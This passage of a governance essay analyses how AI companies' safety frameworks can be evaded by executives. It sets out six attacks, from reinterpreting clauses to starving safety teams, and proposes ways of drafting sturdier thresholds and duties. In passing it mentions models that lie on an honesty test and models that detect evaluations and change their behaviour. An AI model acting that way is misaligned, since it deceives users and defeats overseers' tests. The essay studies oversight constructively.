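The precise limit made the problem obvious, though it did not make xAI comply. Anyone could compare a score of 71.9 with a limit of 50, whereas following the OpenAI dispute required comparing two columns of a table. The model stayed on the market, and California's law was not yet in force. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. That model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it with the test in mind. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

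### Starving the people who apply the rules

All three companies had to explain themselves because outsiders could compare a release with a rule. Outsiders find it much harder to notice when a company weakens its testing staff, and most of what anyone knows about this comes from people who left OpenAI.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. OpenAI had set no yearly amounts, so it could turn down the team's requests for a long time without clearly breaking the promise. In May 2024 the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups (Fortune, 2024). Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny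 products".

That summer Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. If he is right, the company's experts were becoming less able to warn outsiders.

A separate Preparedness team tested models for the dangers the framework covers. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, ran it for less than a year before the company moved him to another research role. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI responded to questions about this by pointing to its newly revised framework, in which it argued that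 frequent releases call for tests it can run at scale, checked occasionally by deeper studies. Automated tests can be both quicker and better, but shortening the tests does not alone breach a framework that sets no minimum testing time.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied it. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected an earlier story and apologised. It now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

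The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that neither side disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each take one area of risk. They disagree over whether that amounts to disbanding the team. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describing the aim as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

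There is a reasonable case for Brockman's view. A central risk team can end up filing warnings that no one acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together, and the people assessing them work alongside the people trying to ship the product. OpenAI also lost much of its senior safety staff that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety systems and of ethics, the chief futurist, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

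This is weak evidence that OpenAI deliberately starved the team of resources, since nobody reported job cuts in the team and OpenAI slowed its next model within days. It does show how little a framework can protect the staff who apply it. The Preparedness Framework gives the oversight role to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, so OpenAI could rearrange the people doing the testing without amending the framework. More than two weeks later, the company and the press still disagreed about whether the team existed.

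### The same thing in government

Freeman and Jacobs use the term "structural deregulation" for hollowing out an agency while its statutes stay in force. Courts can do little about it because judges review particular decisions, and leaving a post empty is rarely a decision that anyone can challenge.

Anne Gorsuch ran the US Environmental Protection Agency from May 1981 to March 1983. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act remained law throughout, but she cut the agency's budget by roughly a fifth. She abolished its separate enforcement office and moved the lawyers into the offices that ran each programme, then reorganised them again within the year.

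By its own count, the agency referred 210 civil cases to the Justice Department in fiscal 1980, before Gorsuch arrived. The number fell to 118 in 1981 and 112 in 1982, her only full fiscal year. It rose to 165 in 1983, when she left midyear, and to 251 in 1984 under her successor, William Ruckelshaus. She took over more than halfway through fiscal 1981, so she wasn't responsible for all of that year's fall. Referrals also don't measure pollution, and Gorsuch argued that cooperating with companies and states would achieve more than suing them. Still, referrals fell by almost half under laws that had barely changed, then recovered within about a year of her departure.

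The EPA recovered because outsiders had some power. Congress demanded documents about the clean-up of toxic waste, Gorsuch withheld them on the president's instructions, and the House of Representatives held her in contempt in December 1982. She resigned three months later. Her successor could start enforcing again at once because the legal duties were still in force.

Congress doesn't oversee AI companies as it does the agency, but a company could still publish figures like the agency's case count. OpenAI published one such figure for GPT-5.3-Codex when it reported that red teams had spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat its cybersecurity safeguards. One figure means little by itself, but if OpenAI reported the hours for every model, people would notice if they fell or if the company stopped reporting them.

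### When companies held back

Leaders have also made sacrifices to follow their frameworks or go beyond them. Anthropic, for example, applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

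That August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many projects involving its Astra model could not resume until they met stricter security rules. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

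These decisions show that leaders who accept the risks will sometimes give up time and revenue on inconclusive evidence. They also go further than the written rules require. OpenAI's framework formally tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not poor alignment. OpenAI nevertheless held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its own alignment standards, which it had begun to tighten only the month before.

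These cases are much weaker evidence about leaders who dismiss the risks, because in each one the people in charge agreed with the decision. Testing whether a framework binds would require a case in which leaders wanted to release a model and the rules stopped them, and none of these clearly qualifies. Outsiders also hear about a biased sample of cases, since a company has much more reason to announce that it held back than that it considered a pause and carried on.

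OpenAI's decisions in February and August are the closest thing to a test of how much a framework's wording matters. In February, the company read a clause narrowly and released the model. In August, it stopped training for longer than any clause plainly required. The same version of the framework was in force both times, so its wording cannot explain the difference. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened between the two decisions, changed how seriously the company's leaders took the problem. It also gave them better evidence of danger, so the comparison is not a clean one.

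These decisions would still leave a successor with monitoring systems, staff who know how to run them, and a public example of a company treating "we cannot rule it out" as a reason to act. Dropping all that would attract attention. But the successor could also cite the February reading of the cybersecurity clause as precedent.

### Six attacks a draft must withstand

An administrator can combine these attacks. OpenAI, for example, defended GPT-5.3-Codex by reinterpreting the clause and citing the lack of a robust test for autonomy.

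| Attack | What the administrator does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret | Adopts a narrower meaning once a release depends on it | The new reading, if the company publishes it |
| Reclassify | Calls a new model an update, a mode or a specialised tool, so that the rule does not apply | A jump in test scores that the label does not explain |
| Ignore | Releases a model that fails the rule | A plain breach, if the rule has a number and the score is public |
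| Starve | Withholds staff, computing power or testing time | Very little until somebody resigns or talks to a reporter |
| Delay | Leaves a promised test, standard or clarification unfinished while releases continue | A missed deadline, if the company set one |
| Rewrite | Amends the text to fit what the company wants to do | A new version, sometimes with an incomplete list of changes |

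## Whom to design for: the case for assuming bad officials, and its costs

The six attacks require an administrator who wants to use them, and at many companies nobody in charge may want to. A rule strict enough to constrain someone who dismisses the risks also constrains a conscientious leader when following it is a mistake. Political theorists have disagreed since at least the eighteenth century about how much of this harm to accept in order to guard against bad officials.

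### The knave principle

Hume gave the classic statement of this case in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He wrote that anyone designing a government should suppose every official to be a knave who wants nothing but private gain. He did not think most people were like that, and admitted it was strange for a maxim to be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He explained this by arguing that people behave worse in groups, because someone acting alone has a reputation to protect, while a party member can count on colleagues' approval for anything that helps the party and soon learns to ignore its opponents. Since assemblies decide by majority, an assembly acts as though it had no honest members whenever most of them follow their own interest.

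An AI company's leaders could easily behave this way. Five executives might each hesitate to release a model alone if its safety were in doubt, then approve it together because, to each of them, the other four seem untroubled.

Hume proposed dividing power so that each body would serve the public by pursuing its own interest. But he noticed that when one person holds a power, as a king does, it is hard to decide how much to grant. Holders differ in ambition, ability and courage, so an amount that is too great for one may be too little for the next. He expected assemblies to vary less. A drafter choosing between a single safety officer and a committee therefore faces a trade-off, since the committee is more predictable but its members feel less personal shame.

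The maxim also misses part of the problem, because incentives that work on a knave may not work on someone who dismisses the risks. To check that person, the drafter needs someone else with both the power and the desire to object.

In *Selections from the Federalist*, a collection of newspaper essays arguing for ratifying the US Constitution, James Madison dismissed purely written limits as "parchment barriers" and cited two states as evidence. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches of government separate, but the governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had decided cases that belonged to the courts and was habitually directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, a council met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether anyone had breached the state's constitution. It found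 that the legislature had passed a great many laws without first printing the bills for the public to read, and had altered judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. The council had much the same job as an outside reviewer of a safety framework, and it reported after the laws had passed.

Madison still saw some use in precise wording. Judges and governors had narrow, well-marked powers, so people would notice at once if either exceeded them. The legislature's powers were so broad that it could hide its encroachments in "complicated and indirect measures". xAI's 50 percent limit on lying also made violations easy to notice, although the company did not comply with it.

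In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving each branch the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. He wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment or pay. A safety officer whom the chief executive appoints, pays and can dismiss may have the means to object, but has strong motives to keep quiet.

Jeremy Bentham faced a case even closer to a company's. In the early 1820s he drafted what he called securities against misrule for Tripoli, under which the ruler would keep his absolute power but announce limits on his own conduct. No court could enforce those limits, so Bentham relied on newspapers and an informed public to compare the ruler's conduct with his promises. Tripoli never adopted the plan, so nobody learned whether publicity would have been enough.

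In the 1980s, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave a reason to plan for the worst official even when the average one is decent: the harm that officials do grows faster than their distance from good conduct. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) describes this as a convexity assumption before criticising the approach. To use invented numbers, if harm equals the square of an official's distance from ideal conduct, an official at distance 0 does no harm and one at distance 4 does 16. Their average distance is 2, which gives a harm of 4, but their average harm is (0 + 16) / 2 = 8, so a designer who planned for the average official would expect half the actual harm.

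The assumption fits AI risk fairly well. Finishing a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did, probably adds almost no danger, but releasing a model that can guide a novice through building a biological weapon could kill a great many people.

### What distrust does to people who would have complied

Frey objected in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* that rules written for knaves can make decent people behave more like knaves. He accepted that laws must deter exploitation, but wanted them to convey trust as well.

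Frey and colleagues describe two ways that control could weaken people's motivation to do what they think is right. People who feel controlled may lose that motivation because the reason for acting now comes from outside. They may also feel that nobody gives them credit for good intentions. The effect should be worse when the person imposing the rule works closely with the people under it, and it can spread to activities that no rule covers. But people who helped make a decision, or who experience a rule as support, may become more committed.

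Their main evidence is tax evasion in Switzerland, whose 26 cantons give citizens different amounts of direct say over policy. Using data from 1965, 1970 and 1978, they compared how much income people hid from the tax authorities. In the most directly democratic cantons, the hidden share was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after allowing for differences such as income and tax rates. They also report that neither the chance of an audit nor the size of the fine had a statistically significant effect. But the audit result only narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance, so it is weak evidence that deterrence fails.

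The Swiss comparison also supports a different conclusion from the one in Frey's title. The cantons where taxpayers were more honest trusted their citizens by giving them tighter control over politicians. The equivalent for a framework would be a company that consults its staff and restrains its executives. Much of the crowding-out evidence concerns the governed rather than the people in power, whom Hume and Madison were writing about.

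*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) provides more direct evidence from a laboratory experiment. Each participant playing the agent received 120 points and could pass any number of them to a partner, the principal. The agent lost one point for each one passed on, and the principal gained two. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group, and agents said what they would give with and without it.

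| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 roughly halved what agents gave, and a minimum of 20 made little difference. Purely selfish agents would have given nothing without a minimum, so any minimum would have increased what they gave. Most of the agents who gave less under a minimum said they took it as a sign of distrust.

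Weak control did the most damage in this experiment because it offended generous agents while requiring little of selfish ones. In a related result, Bohnet, Frey and the economist Steffen Huck found that people performed contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. A framework that is strict in tone but easy to evade may have the same problem.

Averages are a poor guide for anyone worried about catastrophe, though. A minimum of 10 forced agents who would have given nothing to give 10. If the worst agents cause most of the harm, a principal might sensibly accept a lower average to raise the minimum. These are also games for small sums between strangers, and it's hard to say how much of the effect would remain in a job that people chose because they care about it.

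*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes an experiment in which restrictions did less harm when they applied to all agents and were set in advance than when a principal imposed them on one person. Yet principals were less willing to impose the general kind. A drafter can expect the same reluctance at a company with trusted leaders, where strict rules seem unnecessary and slightly rude. But if drafters wait until there is a particular person to distrust, the rules will look like an accusation, and that person may be able to block them.

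### A safety team that mostly believes in the risks

Suppose 25 of a team's 30 testers take the dangers seriously. A framework that treats everyone as a knave would make all 30 log their hours, follow a fixed list of tests and get two signatures to try anything else. They would probably finish the list, but no rule can secure the effort a meaningful test requires. If they felt mistrusted, they might also stop reporting strange results that the list didn't cover.

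The same team would probably find it supportive to have a rule that gives it at least three weeks with every new model, because that rule restrains managers on the testers' behalf.

The drafter can therefore write the framework to guard against the people who can release a model, while letting the testers add tests or ask for more time but not drop the required minimum. The minimum is still necessary because a new chief executive could replace the 25 testers.

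The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a more general way to avoid insulting willing people. He would begin by screening, which means choosing suitable people for a role and shaping their options. Any sanctions should then support the reasons willing people already have for complying, for example through public esteem. Severe penalties come last, for the few who respond to nothing else.

This approach works well for the testers, because a company can hire people who care about the risks, praise them for finding problems and deal with the occasional bad tester later. It works badly for a chief executive who dismisses the risks, because that person controls the hiring and the screening would soon favour people who agree. Escalation also works only if the first offence is survivable and leaves time to respond. A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't retrieve published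 or stolen weights.

Strict limits on executives may even help the good ones. A chief executive who wants to delay a release can tell investors that the rules require it, which is easier to defend than a personal worry.

### Precautions that create new risks

The law professor Adrian Vermeule raises a broader objection in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). He argues that people who design constitutions to prevent the abuse of power often consider only that risk. Each precaution can also be useless, endanger something else of value, or cause the abuse it was meant to prevent. He wants designers to weigh all the risks together.

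The earlier record contains several examples of the drawbacks of designing for bad officials. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's implied pause, a precaution against dangerous releases, distorted the company's own risk assessments. A rigid ban on sharing models with strong hacking abilities would have stopped Anthropic from giving Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that needed to secure their software. Publishing test results in full could show attackers which safeguards had failed.

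Vetoes have this problem too. Publius doubted that an absolute veto over laws would be safe or sufficient, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A safety officer with an absolute veto could be too timid to stop a routine release, or could use the veto to win an unrelated fight within the company.

When a sympathetic team administers an overly strict rule, the most likely harm is probably that people learn to work around it. Alexander Hamilton warned in another Federalist essay against restrictions that a government cannot follow, because each breach, even a necessary one, makes the next easier. If a team has to break a badly written rule twice a year to do its job, its successors will inherit the habit of breaking it along with the rule.

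Vermeule's objection means that drafters need to estimate each rule's drawbacks under good leadership and compare them with its benefits under bad leadership, though it is not a reason to trust the administrator.

### When a rigid rule beats discretion

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that a framework passes to an unsympathetic administrator, and that it then stays in such hands. The chance that this has happened within ten years is

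1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent. At 2 percent a year it would be 18 percent, and at 10 percent a year it would be 65 percent. A drafter could base the yearly figure on how often chief executives leave, how likely a sale of the company is, and how many plausible successors share the founders' worries.

Now compare a rigid rule with leaving the decision to the administrator's judgment. Let p be the chance that an unsympathetic administrator is in charge when the rule applies. Let L be the loss that the rule avoids under that person, and C what its rigidity costs under a good one. The rule is worth having when

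p × L > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by p × C shows that L has to be (1 − p) / p times as large as C. This ratio falls over time because p grows.

| Year | Chance of an unsympathetic administrator | How many times C the loss L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 5 | 23% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |

For example, a rule with L = 30 and C = 10 has an expected benefit of 1.5 and an expected cost of 9.5 in the first year, so discretion is better. The benefit first exceeds the cost in year six, and by year ten the benefit is 12 and the cost is 6. But the company can't wait until year six to adopt the rule, because by then there is about a one in four chance that the person who must approve it doesn't want it.

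The result of the comparison depends on the clause. Publishing how many hours a red team spent on each model barely burdens a good leader, so that requirement can pass the test in the first year. A rule that names one benchmark as the permanent measure of danger is a much greater burden, because benchmarks go out of date. L is also smaller wherever rivals already offer equally dangerous models.

So far the calculation assumes that an unsympathetic administrator obeys the rule. Let s be the chance that it actually holds, and V the value of a visible failure when it doesn't. The condition becomes

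p × [s × L + (1 − s) × V] > (1 − p) × C

If the rule above holds only a third of the time and nobody notices the breaches, its benefit in year ten falls from 12 to 4, below the cost of 6. A good leader still bears the rule's full burden even though a bad one mostly escapes it. If outsiders notice the breaches and their response is worth 10, the benefit rises to about 6.7 and the rule is narrowly worthwhile again. Crowding out would add to C, which could be enough to reverse this result.

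This model is crude because it treats administrators as either good or bad and requires estimates of catastrophic losses that nobody can make with confidence. But it shows how much depends on s. A drafter who cannot explain why a hostile administrator would obey a rule has no good reason to burden everyone else with it.

### Why the powerful ever obey a document

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a constitution binds the people who hold power. Thomas Hobbes had written that a ruler who can repeal the laws is not bound by them, since "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". The usual reply is that courts enforce the constitution, which leaves unexplained why people with armies obey judges. A company that appoints a board committee or a trust to enforce its framework likewise needs to explain why the people running the company would obey that body.

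Levinson's answer is partly that rules help people coordinate. People who disagree about almost everything still gain from having settled rules, and would find it hard to negotiate new ones. Rules also help people resist together. An election gives the public a shared signal, so if the loser refuses to leave office, everyone knows at the same moment to object. A clear threshold could give a company's employees a similar signal. Two hundred engineers who each think a release is probably unwise may do nothing, but they could act together if they can all see that the model failed a test the company promised to respect.

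Reputation and reciprocity also restrain rulers. A party in power respects the rules because it expects to be out of power later. This requires clear terms, patience and a relationship with no obvious end. AI developers may not meet those conditions. If a company expects whoever first builds a far more capable system to gain a permanent lead, it has little reason to protect its reputation beyond that point.

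Arrangements also last because people invest in them. Lobbyists who have learned how an agency works defend it, and homeowners defend the tax deduction for mortgage interest. Levinson doubts that climate rules would outlast the public enthusiasm that passed them unless some businesses profited from keeping them. A framework will likewise be harder to remove if customers' contracts refer to it, insurers use it to price their policies, and engineers have built the release process around its tests, because these people will have reasons to defend it even if they don't believe in the risks.

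The process can also run the other way, with leaders driving out the people who oppose them. James Michael Curley, several times mayor of Boston, is said to have used hostile rhetoric and policies to encourage his wealthier opponents to leave the city, which improved his chances with the voters who remained. A chief executive could similarly make safety staff miserable enough to quit. Each resignation would leave fewer people inside to defend the framework, and after a year or two the remaining workforce might sincerely support dropping it.

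Habit protects old constitutions because people stop thinking of the rules as a choice. It can't yet do much to protect a framework like Anthropic's, which changes too often for staff to think of the text as permanent.

Chafetz, replying to Levinson, argued that self-interest cannot fully explain why people comply, because they also feel morally obliged to accept what their community has decided. A chief executive might honour a framework she thinks is silly for this reason, as people keep promises they regret. Drafters therefore have some reason to write commitments as promises to named groups, such as employees or customers, but it would be unwise to rely on this sense of obligation. Levinson points out that people with a strong sense of duty often put their larger goals first, as Abraham Lincoln did when he exceeded his constitutional powers to save the Union. An executive who believes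 that AI will cure diseases and that its dangers are invented could likewise break the rules with a clear conscience.

All these forces weaken as the stakes rise. Levinson quotes the scholar David Strauss's remark that "the text matters most for the least important questions". Nobody disputes how long a US president's term lasts, because most people care more about having a fixed date than about which date it is. When the outcome matters enormously, powerful people find a way to interpret even clear words so that they aren't bound by them. A framework will therefore be least reliable in the situation it exists for, when a valuable model is ready and a rule requires the developer to wait.

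Levinson thinks that rules about who decides can last longer than rules about what they must decide, because people care about procedures mainly for the results they expect. Before anyone knows which model a procedure will delay, few people have a strong reason to fight it. The best time for a company to decide who can stop a release is therefore well before anyone badly wants a particular release.

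## Writing thresholds and duties that leave little room for interpretation

Every commitment in a framework leaves something for somebody to decide later, and the drafter chooses how much. Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The best-known economic account of the difference is Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge works out what a standard requires afterwards, for the case at hand.

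Kaplow's comparison depends mainly on cost. A rule is expensive to write because somebody has to study the problem in advance. A standard is cheap to write but expensive to use, since people have to guess what it means and a judge has to settle the question each time. In simplified form, a rule is the better choice when

n × a > P

Here P is the extra cost of writing the rule, n is the number of times it will apply, and a is the saving each time. Rules therefore suit common, similar cases, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

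That seems to favour standards for AI, where the cases are new and poorly understood. Microsoft makes this argument for its qualitative thresholds in a passage that METR reproduces, citing their "important flexibility" while knowledge of the risks is still developing.

But the comparison assumes that whoever interprets the standard is trying to get it right. In a company's framework, that person is often the one who wants to release the model. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero can sincerely conclude that almost any safeguard is "adequate". If p is the chance that such a person is in charge, and d is the harm their reading does each time, the condition becomes

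n × (a + p × d) > P

With invented values of P = 100, n = 10 and a = 4, the rule saves 40 and isn't worth writing. If p is 0.4 and d is 20, the rule becomes worth writing because it saves 120.

### Two triggers in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and the public version of the report was "significantly redacted". An administrator could avoid the review by keeping either condition from being met.

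Anthropic defined a model as highly capable "if we conclude" that it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. For the time being, it would apply its test of two years' progress in one year. Although that test includes a number, Anthropic did not specify how to measure progress or when it had to reach a conclusion, so an administrator could avoid classifying any model as highly capable by never reaching one.

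Anthropic drafted the redaction trigger more carefully. Redactions are significant if they remove information that a "reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important, so that readers of the public version can't judge whether they agree with the report. Courts often use a similar reasonable-person test, but there a judge decides what that person would think. Here the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find a report significantly redacted, so a chief executive can't block a finding by the trust. But all four can stay silent, and nobody has to consult an external researcher.

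Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, has the same definition of "significantly redacted", but the company must now disclose that each redaction exists. The trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

The definition of "highly capable" changed much more. A model now qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold, which can happen in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of models by 9, a year at double the pace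 would multiply it by 81.

For the second route, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic added the acceleration condition in July because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. Steady progress therefore would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. That is a sensible aim, but each extra condition gives an unsympathetic administrator another chance to decide that the threshold has not been met.

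A dispute over the new wording soon followed. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

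On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared later METR findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build. Although the definition gave a precise factor of two, careful readers had disagreed for months because the policy did not specify how to measure it.

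A reasonable safety researcher would surely want to see the sentence missing from the public version. But as long as Anthropic held that it had no highly capable model, the redactions alone could not make a review mandatory.

Anthropic arranged outside reviews anyway, though not always on the policy's terms. Under the policy, the reviewer in a compulsory review may publish anything except confidential information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but later leaders might use that right.

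### Measurable proxies and fixed baselines

A proxy is something that testers can measure in place of a danger they can't measure directly. A drafter should set the trigger some way below the score at which danger begins, because models improve between tests and scores contain errors. A rough formula for this margin is

m = g × t + e

where g is the monthly rise in scores, t is the number of months between tests, and e is the likely error. Suppose danger begins at 80 percent, scores rise by 4 points a month, tests take place every three months, and the error is 6 points. The margin is then 18 points, so the trigger belongs at 62 percent. Even that could be too little, since OpenAI's score on one set of simulated attacks jumped by 27 points between consecutive models.

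The drawback is that some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need, and legitimate users will be refused help. The wording around the number also matters. xAI's framework described thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", and the word "may" could allow it to treat a limit as optional.

Comparisons need a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic now uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Without a fixed date, the baseline would rise whenever a competitor released a stronger model, and the marginal risk argument would become part of the definition. However, a 2021 baseline will eventually count help that anyone can get elsewhere.

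### Presuming that a model has crossed the threshold

A drafter can also presume that a model has crossed a threshold unless the company shows otherwise. METR's main estimate in November was that one index of Anthropic's capabilities was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold were simply a doubling of that rate, the interval would be too wide to prove either that Anthropic had crossed it or that it had not, so Anthropic would be treated as having crossed it only if the company had the burden of proof.

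Anthropic adopted a presumption of this kind in version 2.0 of its policy. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That approach helps explain why Anthropic applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

A presumption that a threshold has been crossed is weak if the company judges its own rebuttal. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean the risk was high. If the framework had included such a presumption and made METR the judge, the threshold would have counted as crossed until Anthropic improved its case.

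Presuming that a model has a dangerous ability can place a heavy burden on a careful company, because it is hard to prove that an ability is absent. For some dangerous abilities, nobody may ever be able to prove this, and the presumption then becomes a permanent requirement.

### No release without a result

If a required evaluation is missing or late, the model should stay unreleased by default. This gives the person who wants the release a reason to avoid delay. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, the penalty under such a clause would have been a three-day wait.

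A deadline has to run from an event the administrator can't postpone. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis of certain internal models within 30 days of "determining" that they pose significantly greater risks, so delaying the determination also delays the deadline. A better starting point would be the day most employees get access to the model. METR used those dates in its assessment, which shows that Anthropic can supply them.

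A default like this gives slow or stubborn testers a lot of power and could delay an urgent security fix. A drafter could exempt fixes that don't change a model's abilities, but someone would still have to decide which fixes qualify.

### An outside party to settle ambiguity

Anthropic leaves questions of interpretation to its Responsible Scaling Officer, currently the co-founder Sam McCandlish. A framework could instead name an outside body to answer them within a fixed time and publish its answers. The stricter reading would apply while the company waited. Courts similarly read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. If OpenAI's framework had included such a clause, the company could not have announced its own reading of the cybersecurity table on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

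An outsider needs enough information to decide well. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The public may still have to trust the outsider's conclusions without being able to check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

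### Staff, compute and time as quantities

Version 3.4 makes the same officer responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources". An unsympathetic administrator could call almost any budget sufficient, but would find it harder to dispute whether 21 days had passed or whether ten full-time testers were on the payroll. Such quantities also go out of date more slowly than benchmarks.

A required minimum of regular testing can uncover problems nobody suspects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic missed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. The company might have found the gap sooner if it had been required to spend a set number of hours each month attacking every live filter.

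The drafter has to choose between fixed amounts and percentages. Anthropic used to give its unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff and now promises them to at least 200 employees. That number is easy to check, but it becomes a smaller part of the workforce as the company grows. For computing power, a percentage is safer because any fixed amount soon becomes tiny compared with the total. The percentage should apply to each model or each quarter so that the company can't keep postponing it, as OpenAI could with its promise to the Superalignment team.

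The cost of minimums is that managers tend to treat them as targets. Ten bored testers can also fill 21 days without learning much.

### When precise rules go wrong

Precise tests go out of date. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping several numbers from its first policy, and its best task-based tests of AI research ability have since saturated, meaning models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. A drafter can make each test expire after a year, or as soon as a model scores above 90 percent, and require the company to treat the threshold as crossed until it has a harder test. This would give an administrator a reason to pay for the replacement. But even a conscientious team could have to treat the threshold as crossed for months if nobody knew how to build one.

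Companies can also game metrics by training a model on the test questions, submitting its weakest version or stopping testing when they get a result they like. The model may also distort the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Keeping tests secret helps prevent training on the questions, but it helps less against a model that recognises test conditions.

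A threshold is harder to game if any one of several tests can trigger it. If an administrator has an even chance of gaming each of three tests, and the chances are independent, the chance of gaming all three is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. But adding tests also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the three has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

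The most difficult objection is Karnofsky's argument that burdensome thresholds give leaders a reason not to conclude that a model has crossed them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects a leading company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour thresholds even then. More precise wording doesn't remove this temptation, and leaders may put pressure on the test instead of the interpretation.

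A partial solution is for one group to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and publish its finding, and for a different group to decide what to do about it. The testers would then not have to choose between reporting honestly and avoiding a halt that could cost billions. Anthropic's early declaration in November is some evidence that this helps.

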